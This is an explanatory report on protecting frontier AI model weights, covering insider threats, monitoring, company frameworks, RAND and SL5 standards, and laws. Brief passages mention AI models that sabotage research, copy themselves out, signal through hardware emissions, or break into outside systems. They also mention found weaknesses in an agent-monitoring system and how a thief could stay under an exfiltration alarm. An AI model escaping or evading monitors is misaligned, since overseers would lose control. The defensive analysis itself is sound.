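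The two-person rule therefore applies to people whose dishonesty the standard did not cover. It makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop them. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it, including by recruiting insiders, because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. That reason may not hold for a more capable model.

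*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, and takes these to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a team might bribe an employee who can request access to the weights, and it is hard to tell from the wording whether Anthropic had committed to preventing that.

When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic promised to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It replaced the underlying policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires security to cover insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

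An incident that year showed how long misuse can go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights. Because the contractors were using an API, the incident did not test the limits on outgoing data. However, 23 days of warning would help little if a company took several weeks to notice a theft.

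### Finding two people among 5,000

Monitoring has to distinguish theft from ordinary work, and thieves are rare. Take a company with 5,000 staff, two of them malicious, and a system that flags 90 per cent of malicious employees but also 1 per cent of honest ones. On average, it flags

0.9 × 2 + 0.01 × 4,998 ≈ 1.8 + 50 ≈ 52 people

Fewer than two of the flagged employees are guilty, so a flagged employee has about a 97 per cent chance of being innocent. If the system produced false alarms at this rate every month, and they fell on people at random, it would flag more than 560 honest employees at least once in a year.

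SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security company Hoxhunt, who compares detecting insider threats to finding "needles in boxes of needles". Everyone being monitored has authorised access, and most are doing their jobs.

An investigator should therefore respond to a flag by examining the event that caused it, such as a large transfer or a login at an unusual hour. Logs and a project plan will often provide an innocent explanation. Interviewing or suspending all 52 people would harm about 50 honest employees and warn the thieves.

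Unfair treatment would also weaken security, because employees who fear suspicion may stop reporting their own mistakes and what they notice about colleagues. Their reports can be valuable. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But the figure leaves out honest employees who behaved similarly, and there may be many more of them.

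Less intrusive monitoring of staff is often more accurate too. Reading private messages or tracking foreign travel intrudes on everyone and produces many signs unrelated to theft. Treating family ties abroad as suspicious would also concentrate false alarms on immigrants. Recording each use of the weights is less intrusive and more relevant. RAND recommends telling staff about this monitoring, partly because knowing about it may deter some of them.

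Limiting access makes monitoring more accurate. If only 100 people can use the weights and both malicious employees are among them, the same system flags about three people, two of whom are probably guilty. Restricted interfaces also help by making normal behaviour more predictable. At SL4, RAND wants the system to alert on any communication that does not match a short list of known uses. If a server normally returns only short answers, a long stream of unreadable data is suspicious no matter who requested it.

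Developers can also plant a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use. Opening the copy triggers an alert, and false alarms should be rare. Anthropic uses honeypots, although RAND says many experts consider them ineffective.

Monitoring does not work if a thief can delete the logs, as xAI alleges one of its engineers did. At SL4, hardware protects the logs. For example, the monitoring system can send them through a one-way link to a separate network, where the engineers who run the main systems cannot edit them.

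### Vetting and supporting staff

At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Screening has failed even in organisations with strong reasons to be careful. RAND's examples include Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, and Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who both spied for the Soviet Union.

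Support for employees can stop some recruitment attempts early. RAND describes a form of extortion in which a recruiter persuades someone to do something that seems minor, such as copying one file, and then threatens to report them unless they do more. This threat is weaker if employees can admit the first mistake and keep their jobs. RAND also suggests telling staff that the company will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, even if it results from negligence. Following this advice too strictly would strengthen the recruiter's threat.

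The insider programme in RAND's SL3 follows the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first published in 2020 for organisations of all kinds and revised on 9 September 2026. The new edition has more on remote work, access control, visitor screening and employees who leave on bad terms, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Departures are relevant to AI companies too, since both Ding and Peter Kisang Kim took files shortly before leaving their jobs.

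CISA had already published advice in January on forming a team from several disciplines to manage insider threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* lists a broader view of risk factors and faster recognition of patterns among the expected benefits. This is plausible because a security team may see an unusual download without knowing, as the personnel department does, that the employee has just resigned, which makes the download more concerning.

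At US defence contractors that handle classified information, the official in charge of the insider threat programme must complete a specified training course, according to DCSA (2026), the agency that oversees these companies. The rule ensures that each programme is run by a trained person, but a completed course does not show that the programme would catch a spy.

There is much less evidence that such programmes reduce theft than advice on how to run them. In industry research cited by SecureWorld, 77 per cent of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months, and a fifth of those had more than 20 incidents. Carl Windsor, Fortinet's security chief, told SecureWorld that most of these losses come from routine carelessness, such as sending a file to the wrong address. Surveys like this are therefore weak evidence about deliberate theft, and several people who comment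 on them work for companies that sell security products.

CISA's new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. SecureWorld notes that it does not cover AI agents that have access to a company's systems. Background checks and staff support do not apply to these agents, so limiting their permissions matters even more. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet recommends restricting each agent to the resources it needs. His employer, Illumio, has a commercial interest in this advice, which nonetheless matches what RAND proposes for people.

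### The cost to research

These controls vary greatly in how much they slow research. An interface that hides the weights does little to hinder people who need only a model's answers. It mainly hinders researchers who change the model or study its internal workings (interpretability). In 2024, RAND noted that many existing debugging and interpretability tools gave users full access to the weights and did not fit any of its recommended interfaces.

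An interpretability researcher might want to record what happens inside a model with 100 layers, each of which passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. A complete record takes 2 megabytes per token, so RAND's monthly quota of 1 gigabyte would cover only 500 tokens, or about 375 words. The researcher could instead analyse the record on the protected server and take out only the results. This would work for many experiments, but someone would have to build the tools first, and exploring unfamiliar data would be slower.

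Approvals take time as well. If 100 researchers each make two requests a day and each request takes five minutes to check, the approvers spend almost 17 hours a day on them. Permissions that last longer would reduce this work but give a dishonest employee more time to misuse them. A 24-hour wait is tolerable for a program that rarely changes, but ten successive corrections would take at least ten days. Developers therefore have a practical reason, as well as a security one, to keep the code that handles weights small and separate from the code that researchers change every day.

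Anthropic says its new checks on code changes did not significantly slow engineering, but it gave no measurements. The checks included additional reviews for some changes, and the company used Claude to help review routine ones, especially in less sensitive files. At the time, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above RAND's 5 per cent minimum for large organisations at SL3.

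RAND's experts disagreed most about measures at the stricter levels, SL4 and SL5, that would significantly affect productivity, collaboration and company culture. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and that its limits on outgoing data help it prepare for this. Researchers on such a network could no longer download a software library or send a result to a colleague whenever they liked, so a developer would have to decide which experiments justify the delay.

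## What developers promise and what standards and laws require

Frontier developers have so far largely decided for themselves how much delay to accept for better security. The biggest companies publish frameworks that describe when they will strengthen their defences, two groups of researchers have turned RAND's security levels into detailed controls, and several governments have passed laws. Most of these frameworks and laws commit a developer to having a plan for protecting its weights, but few specify which attackers the plan must stop, and outsiders can rarely check whether it would stop them.

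### Five companies' promises

Anthropic is the most specific about which attackers it means. Its ASL-3 standard of 2025 covers attacks by criminals, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not by states that target the company. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead used RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google said its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

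The other three companies have promised less. In August 2025, xAI said its security should prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of control, such as access management and outside audits, but does not name a class of attacker that they should withstand. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to protect the most dangerous models from hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That condition makes it hard to tell when Meta would have broken its promise.

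| Developer | Attackers or level named | Insiders | Trigger for stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Criminals and corporate spies | "Basic" insiders only | Ability to help make weapons of mass destruction |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 to SL4 | Implied from SL3 upwards | Dangerous abilities, including AI research |
| OpenAI (2025) | None | A risk programme, with no stated level | "High" or "Critical" abilities |
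| Meta (2025) | None | Access for a small group only | "High" or "critical" risk |
| xAI (2025) | Non-state attackers | No separate promise | One general goal |

None of the five developers makes a specific promise about side channels. Google's recommendation of SL4 implies some protection against them, because SL4 is the lowest level at which RAND requires it.

The companies also judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold and whether their defences are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI both provide for outside audits or tests of their security, but neither has published a result that shows which attackers the defences would stop.

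Anthropic's promises became less binding in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy. The earlier policy required the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for the company's current security. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3 also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the strictest security measures are industry recommendations. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

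The new policy extends security to insiders, an improvement on the earlier standard, which excluded everyone with lasting access to the weights. But a goal in a roadmap gives a security team less power than a rule that stops a training run. Anthropic made the change for the same reason Google set its condition. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, while a less careful competitor may soon have a similar model that thieves could steal.

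### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI named some of its defences against theft, including controls on outgoing data and programmes to reduce insider risk, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. The company also warned that its own models' success rate in hacking exercises had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025).

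The following summer, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Around the same time, OpenAI found that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until it met stricter security controls. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

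In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI explained that it had slowed down because developing and testing models with these capabilities internally had become riskier. The changes it announced include more isolated test environments, less internet access and further controls on access to model weights. These measures are mainly meant to stop a model from getting out. Many of them also make theft harder, since a program that cannot reach the internet cannot send weights there, whoever is giving it instructions. OpenAI has not said which human attackers the new controls should stop.

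The company's staff had other complaints about security, mainly that too many people could read sensitive code. Its "internal security sprint" in the autumn was a response to press questions about these complaints. A developer could isolate its models very well and still leave design documents open to most employees.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Some revision was unavoidable because the 2025 version required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which the framework itself did not specify. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September and began releasing it to selected customers soon afterwards. It therefore had to write the standard for its most dangerous models while it had a commercial reason to release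 one. An outside standard finished beforehand would avoid that conflict of interest.

### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND's SL3 study of August 2026 is the most practical candidate. It adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many US government contractors already use this catalogue, so they can add to their existing controls and keep the same paperwork. RAND expects implementation to take six to twelve months.

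The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. In the 2024 study, eight of the 38 vectors were out of reach for attackers up to OC3, which leaves a similar number, 30.

RAND's 2024 study includes physical security and checks on staff in SL3, but not protection against emanations. A well-equipped spy could therefore record signals from the accelerators of a company that meets SL3. Omitting this protection is reasonable if criminals are the main concern, because they usually have easier ways in. But meeting SL3 should not reassure anyone who is worried about foreign intelligence services, whether these use antennas or recruit employees.

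### A draft standard for SL5

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, co-led by Lisa Thiergart, plans for defence against the strongest attackers. It brings together former government officials and staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the industry is on a path where it will probably automate AI research before it reaches SL5. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within months of deciding to.

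Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, so it repeats selected controls from that document and adds what SL5 requires. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among the contributors, but according to the acknowledgements, contributing does not imply endorsement.

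In this design, the whole SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that train, run or study the protected models. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run in the enclaves, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

Thiergart and colleagues set stricter requirements for side channels than any company framework does. They require radio shielding around every room where staff or machines handle protected information, and filtered power to stop information leaking through the supply lines. Racks inside the enclaves need their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, partly because an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

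A reduction of 100 decibels makes a signal ten billion times weaker. Suppose a listener would otherwise receive it at ten thousand times the strength of the noise. Behind the shield, it is a million times weaker than the noise:

S/N = 10⁴ / 10¹⁰ = 10⁻⁶

By the Shannon–Hartley formula, a channel one gigahertz wide could then carry at most about 1,400 bits a second. A terabyte of weights would take about 180 years to leak at that rate, but a transmitter inside the rack could send a 256-bit key in a fifth of a second. The room's shielding would weaken the signal further. The example shows why the draft also requires each accelerator to keep its keys in a separate protected store.

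The requirements for accelerators are the hardest to meet. An accelerator must itself control which parts of its memory the server can read, encrypt its connections to other accelerators, prove its identity without help from the server, and resist physical tampering where it handles unencrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they still rely on the main processor for some of this. The draft does not require masked arithmetic, so it depends on shields and tamper protection to deal with the signals that computation produces.

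Even when all code is signed, an attacker who controls the server might get data out by running approved operations in an unexpected order, although each operation may be harmless on its own. The draft calls this a composition attack. To defend against it, the accelerator could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or engineers could merge many small operations into one larger program and check it as a whole. It is not yet known whether either defence would work for training and interpretability research.

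For staff, the draft sets out five sensitivity levels, each with stricter vetting and monitoring than the one below:

| Level | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure, confidentiality agreement, periodic checks |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

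Under the SL5 draft, only people at level 5 may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. The company would re-vet staff every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. RAND's 2024 study recommended screening people with access to weights every six months at SL3, a much lower security level. The SL5 draft adds continuous monitoring, so it is not necessarily weaker, but the difference suggests there is little agreement on how often to screen staff.

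Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough. A company can ask an applicant to fill in a form like the one the US government uses for security clearances, but it cannot search government records to check the answers. They suggest that governments may have to help, through classified contracts or new legal powers. Privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where many of the industry's employees work in San Francisco, could also restrict monitoring.

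### What the SL5 draft leaves open

The draft sets no figure for the limit on outgoing data. NIST's catalogue deliberately leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and Thiergart and colleagues fill in only some of them. The draft says the limit should make theft infeasible within an acceptable time, but each company would decide what time is acceptable. Two companies with the same model could therefore both claim to follow the rule, even if a thief would need decades to copy the weights from one and only weeks from the other.

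A low limit would also restrict training across data centres. Each weight enclave has to be in a single building, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes Microsoft as connecting data centres in different places to train one model in almost real time. The sites may have to exchange sets of numbers as large as the model itself. At RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 per cent of the model's size a year, one such exchange would take 20 years. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying updates between buildings once a day, but call this speculative.

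Who inspects the buildings is also unresolved. The draft borrows US rules for rooms in which officials handle intelligence secrets. The government accredits those rooms, whereas an AI company's own security chief or site manager would accredit its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. It seems a poor way to save effort, because the company doing the inspection would also face the consequences of failing it.

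The draft treats AI models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves as a kind of insider. It does not yet include measures specific to these models, although isolation and limits on outgoing data would help.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres

America's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *Securing AI Data Center*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson that NIST published in July 2026 as SP 800-239. The draft is an early step towards those standards. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and lists threats that this guidance may not cover.

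The draft mentions side channels mainly as a risk when several customers share hardware. It also warns about uncleared memory and Rowhammer. It doesn't cover recovering weights from power use or radio emissions, but it does describe the small management processor that lets administrators control a server remotely. This processor also records temperature and power draw. These readings are much too slow to show individual multiplications, but an intruder could use them, without installing a sensor, to see when a large training run starts and stops.

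On hardware, the draft recommends components that verify a machine's software, and confidential computing. Its description of confidential computing is too optimistic, because Guo and Tomlinson write that it keeps data isolated even from the data centre's operators but do not mention physical attacks like TEE.fail.

The short section on insiders covers employees, contractors and administrators, and counts autonomous AI agents as insiders too. The proposed remedies include logging, checking every request, even those from inside the network, and requiring human approval for critical actions. Some high-security sites could also limit the rate of outgoing data. The draft gives no numbers or levels, so developers could not use it to show that they had done enough.

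The NIST document does not cover buildings, power and cooling, suppliers or personnel, which NIST plans to address separately. Most defences against listening devices and dishonest staff fall under those subjects.

SP 800-239 is voluntary but may not stay so in practice. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became requirements for government contractors. It adds that the draft puts more responsibility on data-centre operators than on the companies that own the models or rent the machines. For a developer that rents its computers, the final version could be useful mainly as a list of demands for the rental contract.

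### Duties to publish and duties to protect

A law can require a developer to explain how it protects its weights, or to protect them to a certain standard. A requirement to explain is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether the document exists. The document also helps employees and journalists notice when a company breaks its own rules. But a company that promises little can comply without doing much to protect its weights.

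California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by people inside and outside the company. They may not make materially false statements about the framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

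The law refers to insiders, at least indirectly, but sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could truthfully publish that it defends its weights only against amateurs. It is also allowed to leave out details that would endanger its security or reveal trade secrets. The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might never qualify.

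New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting could help other developers facing the same attacker, but it does not raise the level of protection either.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate". Providers that breach this duty can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

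A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, each company sets a goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, including both insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures such as a register of every place that holds weights, encryption, background checks, confidential computing where appropriate, and inspections for unauthorised devices. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

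The code comes closest to addressing physical side channels with its inspections for devices. Its minimum goal otherwise resembles SL3, since it includes protection against insiders but not necessarily against hostile states. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must convince the regulator that it complies in some other way. The code protects only unreleased weights, since there is little point in guarding a file that anyone can download.

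| Measure | Duty to publish or report | Duty to reach a level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, mainly to the regulator | Yes, but only "adequate" |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign | Yes, a goal with a minimum list of attackers |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, only to follow the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | No set level |
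| NIST SP 800-239 | No | No, unless a contract requires it |

US federal measures are mostly guidance. In addition to SP 800-239, NIST (2025) has issued a preliminary profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and is preparing further overlays on SP 800-53. An export rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

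Trade secret law gives US companies an indirect incentive to secure their weights, because it protects a secret only if the company took reasonable measures to keep it. Google's badge records and transfer logs therefore helped prosecutors in the case against Linwei Ding, even though they did not stop him. However, "reasonable" is a low standard here, and a verdict does not recover stolen weights.

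### What existing certificates leave out

Developers can already obtain several security certificates, but these were not designed for model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines how well existing standards fit a single-owner, single-tenant data centre that trains frontier models. It covers NIST's general frameworks and two standards that companies often cite to customers, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2.

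An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a company manages its security risks systematically. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether the controls a company describes meet general criteria. Both provide a useful independent check, but neither shows that the company could stop a criminal gang, let alone an intelligence agency, from stealing the weights.

The foundation limited its analysis to training sites because every additional type of hardware, owner or use makes the problem much more complicated. This limit is sensible for a first study, but it excludes the data centres that serve customers, where several companies often share responsibility.

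The gaps that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found are in the equipment and its supply chain, so an auditor who only reads a company's policies would miss them.

No frontier developer has published independent verification that its protection meets SL3 or above. Some may have reached SL3, since RAND thinks a company can do so within a year, and some may have been tested confidentially. Without published results, customers and governments have to rely on each company's own description of its security. It is clearer that none has reached SL5, since the Institute for Security and Technology says current best practices "do not reach" it.

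A written standard will not close this gap unless someone enforces it. In a separate report on nuclear, chemical and health care regulation, RAND identified four elements that enforcement systems need, beginning with leadership. Nuclear plants are a helpful comparison because their operators, like frontier developers, protect something that a state might want to steal. But a nuclear plant changes little from year to year, while an AI company may replace its hardware and software several times before inspectors update their rules.

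### The case against detailed rules

That speed is the best argument against detailed standards. A standard written in 2025 would probably have followed Nvidia's advice to use error correction against Rowhammer. GPUThor overcame error correction about a year later. The advice was still worth following, but a company that had passed an inspection on this point might have stopped looking for the weakness.

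The SL5 draft also relies on older rules. For emanations, it uses US government guidance from 1992, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for secure rooms may need a version for AI data centres. Nobody has published tests of how well those rules suit a hall full of accelerators.

Detailed rules can also slow research. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program must first be tested and signed. A researcher who noticed something odd inside a model could not immediately try a different measurement. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the delay by allowing quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, but this helps only if the experiments do not need the protected weights.

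A regulator could instead specify the result, for example that the defences must stop a criminal syndicate with an accomplice among the staff, and let the company choose the methods. The EU code comes close to this. The law firm Wiley Rein similarly encourages companies to ask NIST for flexible guidance that doesn't favour particular technologies. The firm represents businesses that would have to comply, but its argument is sound for software, where engineers can replace a failed defence within days.

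Rules that require a result are harder to verify than rules that require specific controls. An inspector can count background checks in an afternoon, but to test whether a company would withstand a criminal syndicate, skilled people must attack it for weeks, with permission to approach its staff and enter its buildings. Even if they fail, another team might succeed. It therefore makes more sense to combine a required result with regular attacks by an independent team and a short list of basic controls that are unlikely to become outdated, such as a second person's approval for copying weights.

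Hardware requirements need to be more detailed and decided earlier than the rest of the standard. Chip makers take years to develop security features and have to settle them before sending a design to the factory. A developer that wants accelerators that can protect their own memory in 2029 has to put that requirement in its contracts well before then, even if other parts of the standard are still changing.

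## Why so much is unpublished, and what that does to the evidence

A developer ordering accelerators for 2029 has to decide soon which attacks they must withstand, but much of the evidence that would help it decide is secret. Outsiders do not know how secure developers are today. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were far behind. She said she had to rely on her own impressions because no company states its level publicly.

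### Five reasons for silence

Defenders leave some details unpublished to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems but has not published the rate. Two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. METR's *Updates* report that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A full list would help anyone who wanted to evade the monitoring.

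Governments classify what they know about attacks, including those on their own networks. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used program. About 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 for further spying, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The attackers went undetected for roughly 14 months. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the public does not fully know what the attackers copied, partly because governments often keep such details classified.

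Companies worry about lawsuits and competitors. Nevo says private companies often play down a breach. Someone who sues after a theft can use a company's account of its weak security as evidence. That account could also weaken the company's claim that it took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret. When Anthropic gave METR access to its systems in October 2026, it withheld legally privileged information, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. It also withheld the architecture of its models, which would especially interest competitors.

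Contracts prevent outside reviewers from publishing what they learn. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Reuters saw one that bars a company testing AI models from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. METR did all of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

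University researchers often don't have their own data-centre accelerators. They can rent one, but it stays in the cloud company's building, where they cannot open the server or put a sensor beside the chip. Sometimes they cannot change its settings either. The GPUThor researchers, for example, could not change the error correction setting on their rented cards.

### What is missing from the public record

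The lack of hardware has shaped side-channel research. According to Qaiss and colleagues, earlier attacks recovered only a small number of weights. The targets were small devices and one desktop graphics card.

The published record would look the same if nobody could recover weights from a data-centre accelerator, if academics could but had never had the chance to try, or if an intelligence agency had been doing it for years. The simulations by Qaiss and colleagues are evidence that recovering weights is very hard with one family of attacks, but they do not cover methods that remain secret.

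The insider cases have a similar bias because they include only people who were caught. For attacks by states, RAND tried to reduce the bias by including a few methods based only on experts' testimony. Readers cannot check this testimony, and several experts may have had the same case in mind. But requiring public evidence would have limited RAND's list to methods that states had failed to keep secret.

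Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-priority state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who counts only detected attacks will underestimate how often states use advanced methods and how well these work. That seems right, but one of RAND's supporting claims, that most advanced attackers remain undiscovered for years, is weaker. The study it cites for this is about how long unknown software flaws survive, not how long attackers go undetected.

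The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about methods that academics seldom study or that few attackers use, including physical break-ins, supply chain attacks and the recruitment of staff. Their opinions varied especially widely on side channels and on whether some attackers have a large supply of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker.

The experts generally agreed, however, that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. People can agree on this and still disagree about how likely an intelligence service is to succeed with a bribe or a threat.

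Secrecy could explain some of the disagreement about side channels. RAND found that even some senior security experts had never heard of certain tools or assumed they were impossible. Suppose two experts out of ten have seen a secret attack work and rate its feasibility at 4 out of 5, while the other eight rate it at 1. The average is 1.6, well below the score from the two best-informed experts. RAND did not calculate simple averages, but any score near the centre of opinion has this weakness. However, people who work with secret methods may also overestimate how well those methods work elsewhere. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how feasible side-channel attacks are.

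### How little a lack of reported thefts shows

Nobody has publicly reported that a spy stole the weights of a frontier model. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how reassuring this is. Let p be the probability of such a theft before considering the lack of reports, d the chance that the company detects a theft, and r the chance that the public hears of a detected theft. If nobody reports thefts that did not happen, the probability of a theft after hearing nothing is

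P(theft | no report) = p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)

Suppose p is 50 per cent, companies detect one theft in five, and the public hears of a quarter of those. Then dr is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the result is 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49 per cent. Hearing nothing has changed the probability by little more than one percentage point. All these numbers are invented, but other values show what would make the lack of reports more informative:

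| Chance of detecting a theft | Chance that the public then hears of it | Probability of a theft if there is no report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 25 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 16 per cent |

A law that made companies report every theft they detect would help only a little if they miss most thefts, as would better detection if they kept the results to themselves.

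The lack of reports is stronger evidence against frequent theft than against a single theft. If spies had stolen weights ten times, and each theft independently had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be about 60 per cent. Someone who initially thought ten thefts and none were equally likely should therefore lower the probability of ten from 50 to about 37 per cent. The evidence is stronger still against theft by people who want everyone to have the model, because they publish it themselves, as happened with LLaMA.

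Under this formula, a lack of reports can lower the probability that a theft has occurred or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. People who believe that spies have already stolen frontier weights therefore need other reasons.

### Does secrecy make the weights safer?

The argument for secrecy holds only if a description of the defences would give attackers information they do not already have, and would help them more than outside criticism would help the defenders. The defences must also work less well once attackers know about them, and there must be no way to inform the people who need to know without informing attackers too.

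Whether attackers would learn anything new from publication depends on who they are. A criminal group may know little about a developer's systems, but employees use those systems every day, and a state that has recruited an employee can ask that person about them. Secrecy is therefore most useful against weaker outsiders and least useful against the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

It is also hard to show that publication helps attackers more than defenders. TEE.fail gave thieves a way to forge attestations, but if it had not been published, developers might have gone on trusting attestations. RAND gives many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. If a state already has a method, not publishing it mainly keeps it from defenders and criminals.

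In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed the claim that some defences work less well once attackers know them. He argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a complete description of it, as long as the key stays secret. Many people have to know how a system works, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, whereas changing a key is quick. AES follows this principle. Its design is public, and cryptographers have openly tried to break it for more than two decades.

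Only some defences for weights pass Kerckhoffs's test. Suppose a hardware limit lets 50 gigabytes a day leave a server. A thief who knows the limit still needs 40 days to take two terabytes. Suppose instead that the server has no limit, but an alarm goes off when more than 50 gigabytes leave in a day. A thief who knows the threshold can send 49 gigabytes a day and take everything in 41 days without setting off the alarm, or in just over four days after tenfold compression. A thief who doesn't know it might try to send 500 gigabytes on the first day, and staff would have a good chance of noticing.

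A developer can therefore publish most of the design of its defences while keeping some settings and detection rules secret:

| Information | Suitable for publication? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers the defences should stop | Yes | Outsiders can hold the company to it |
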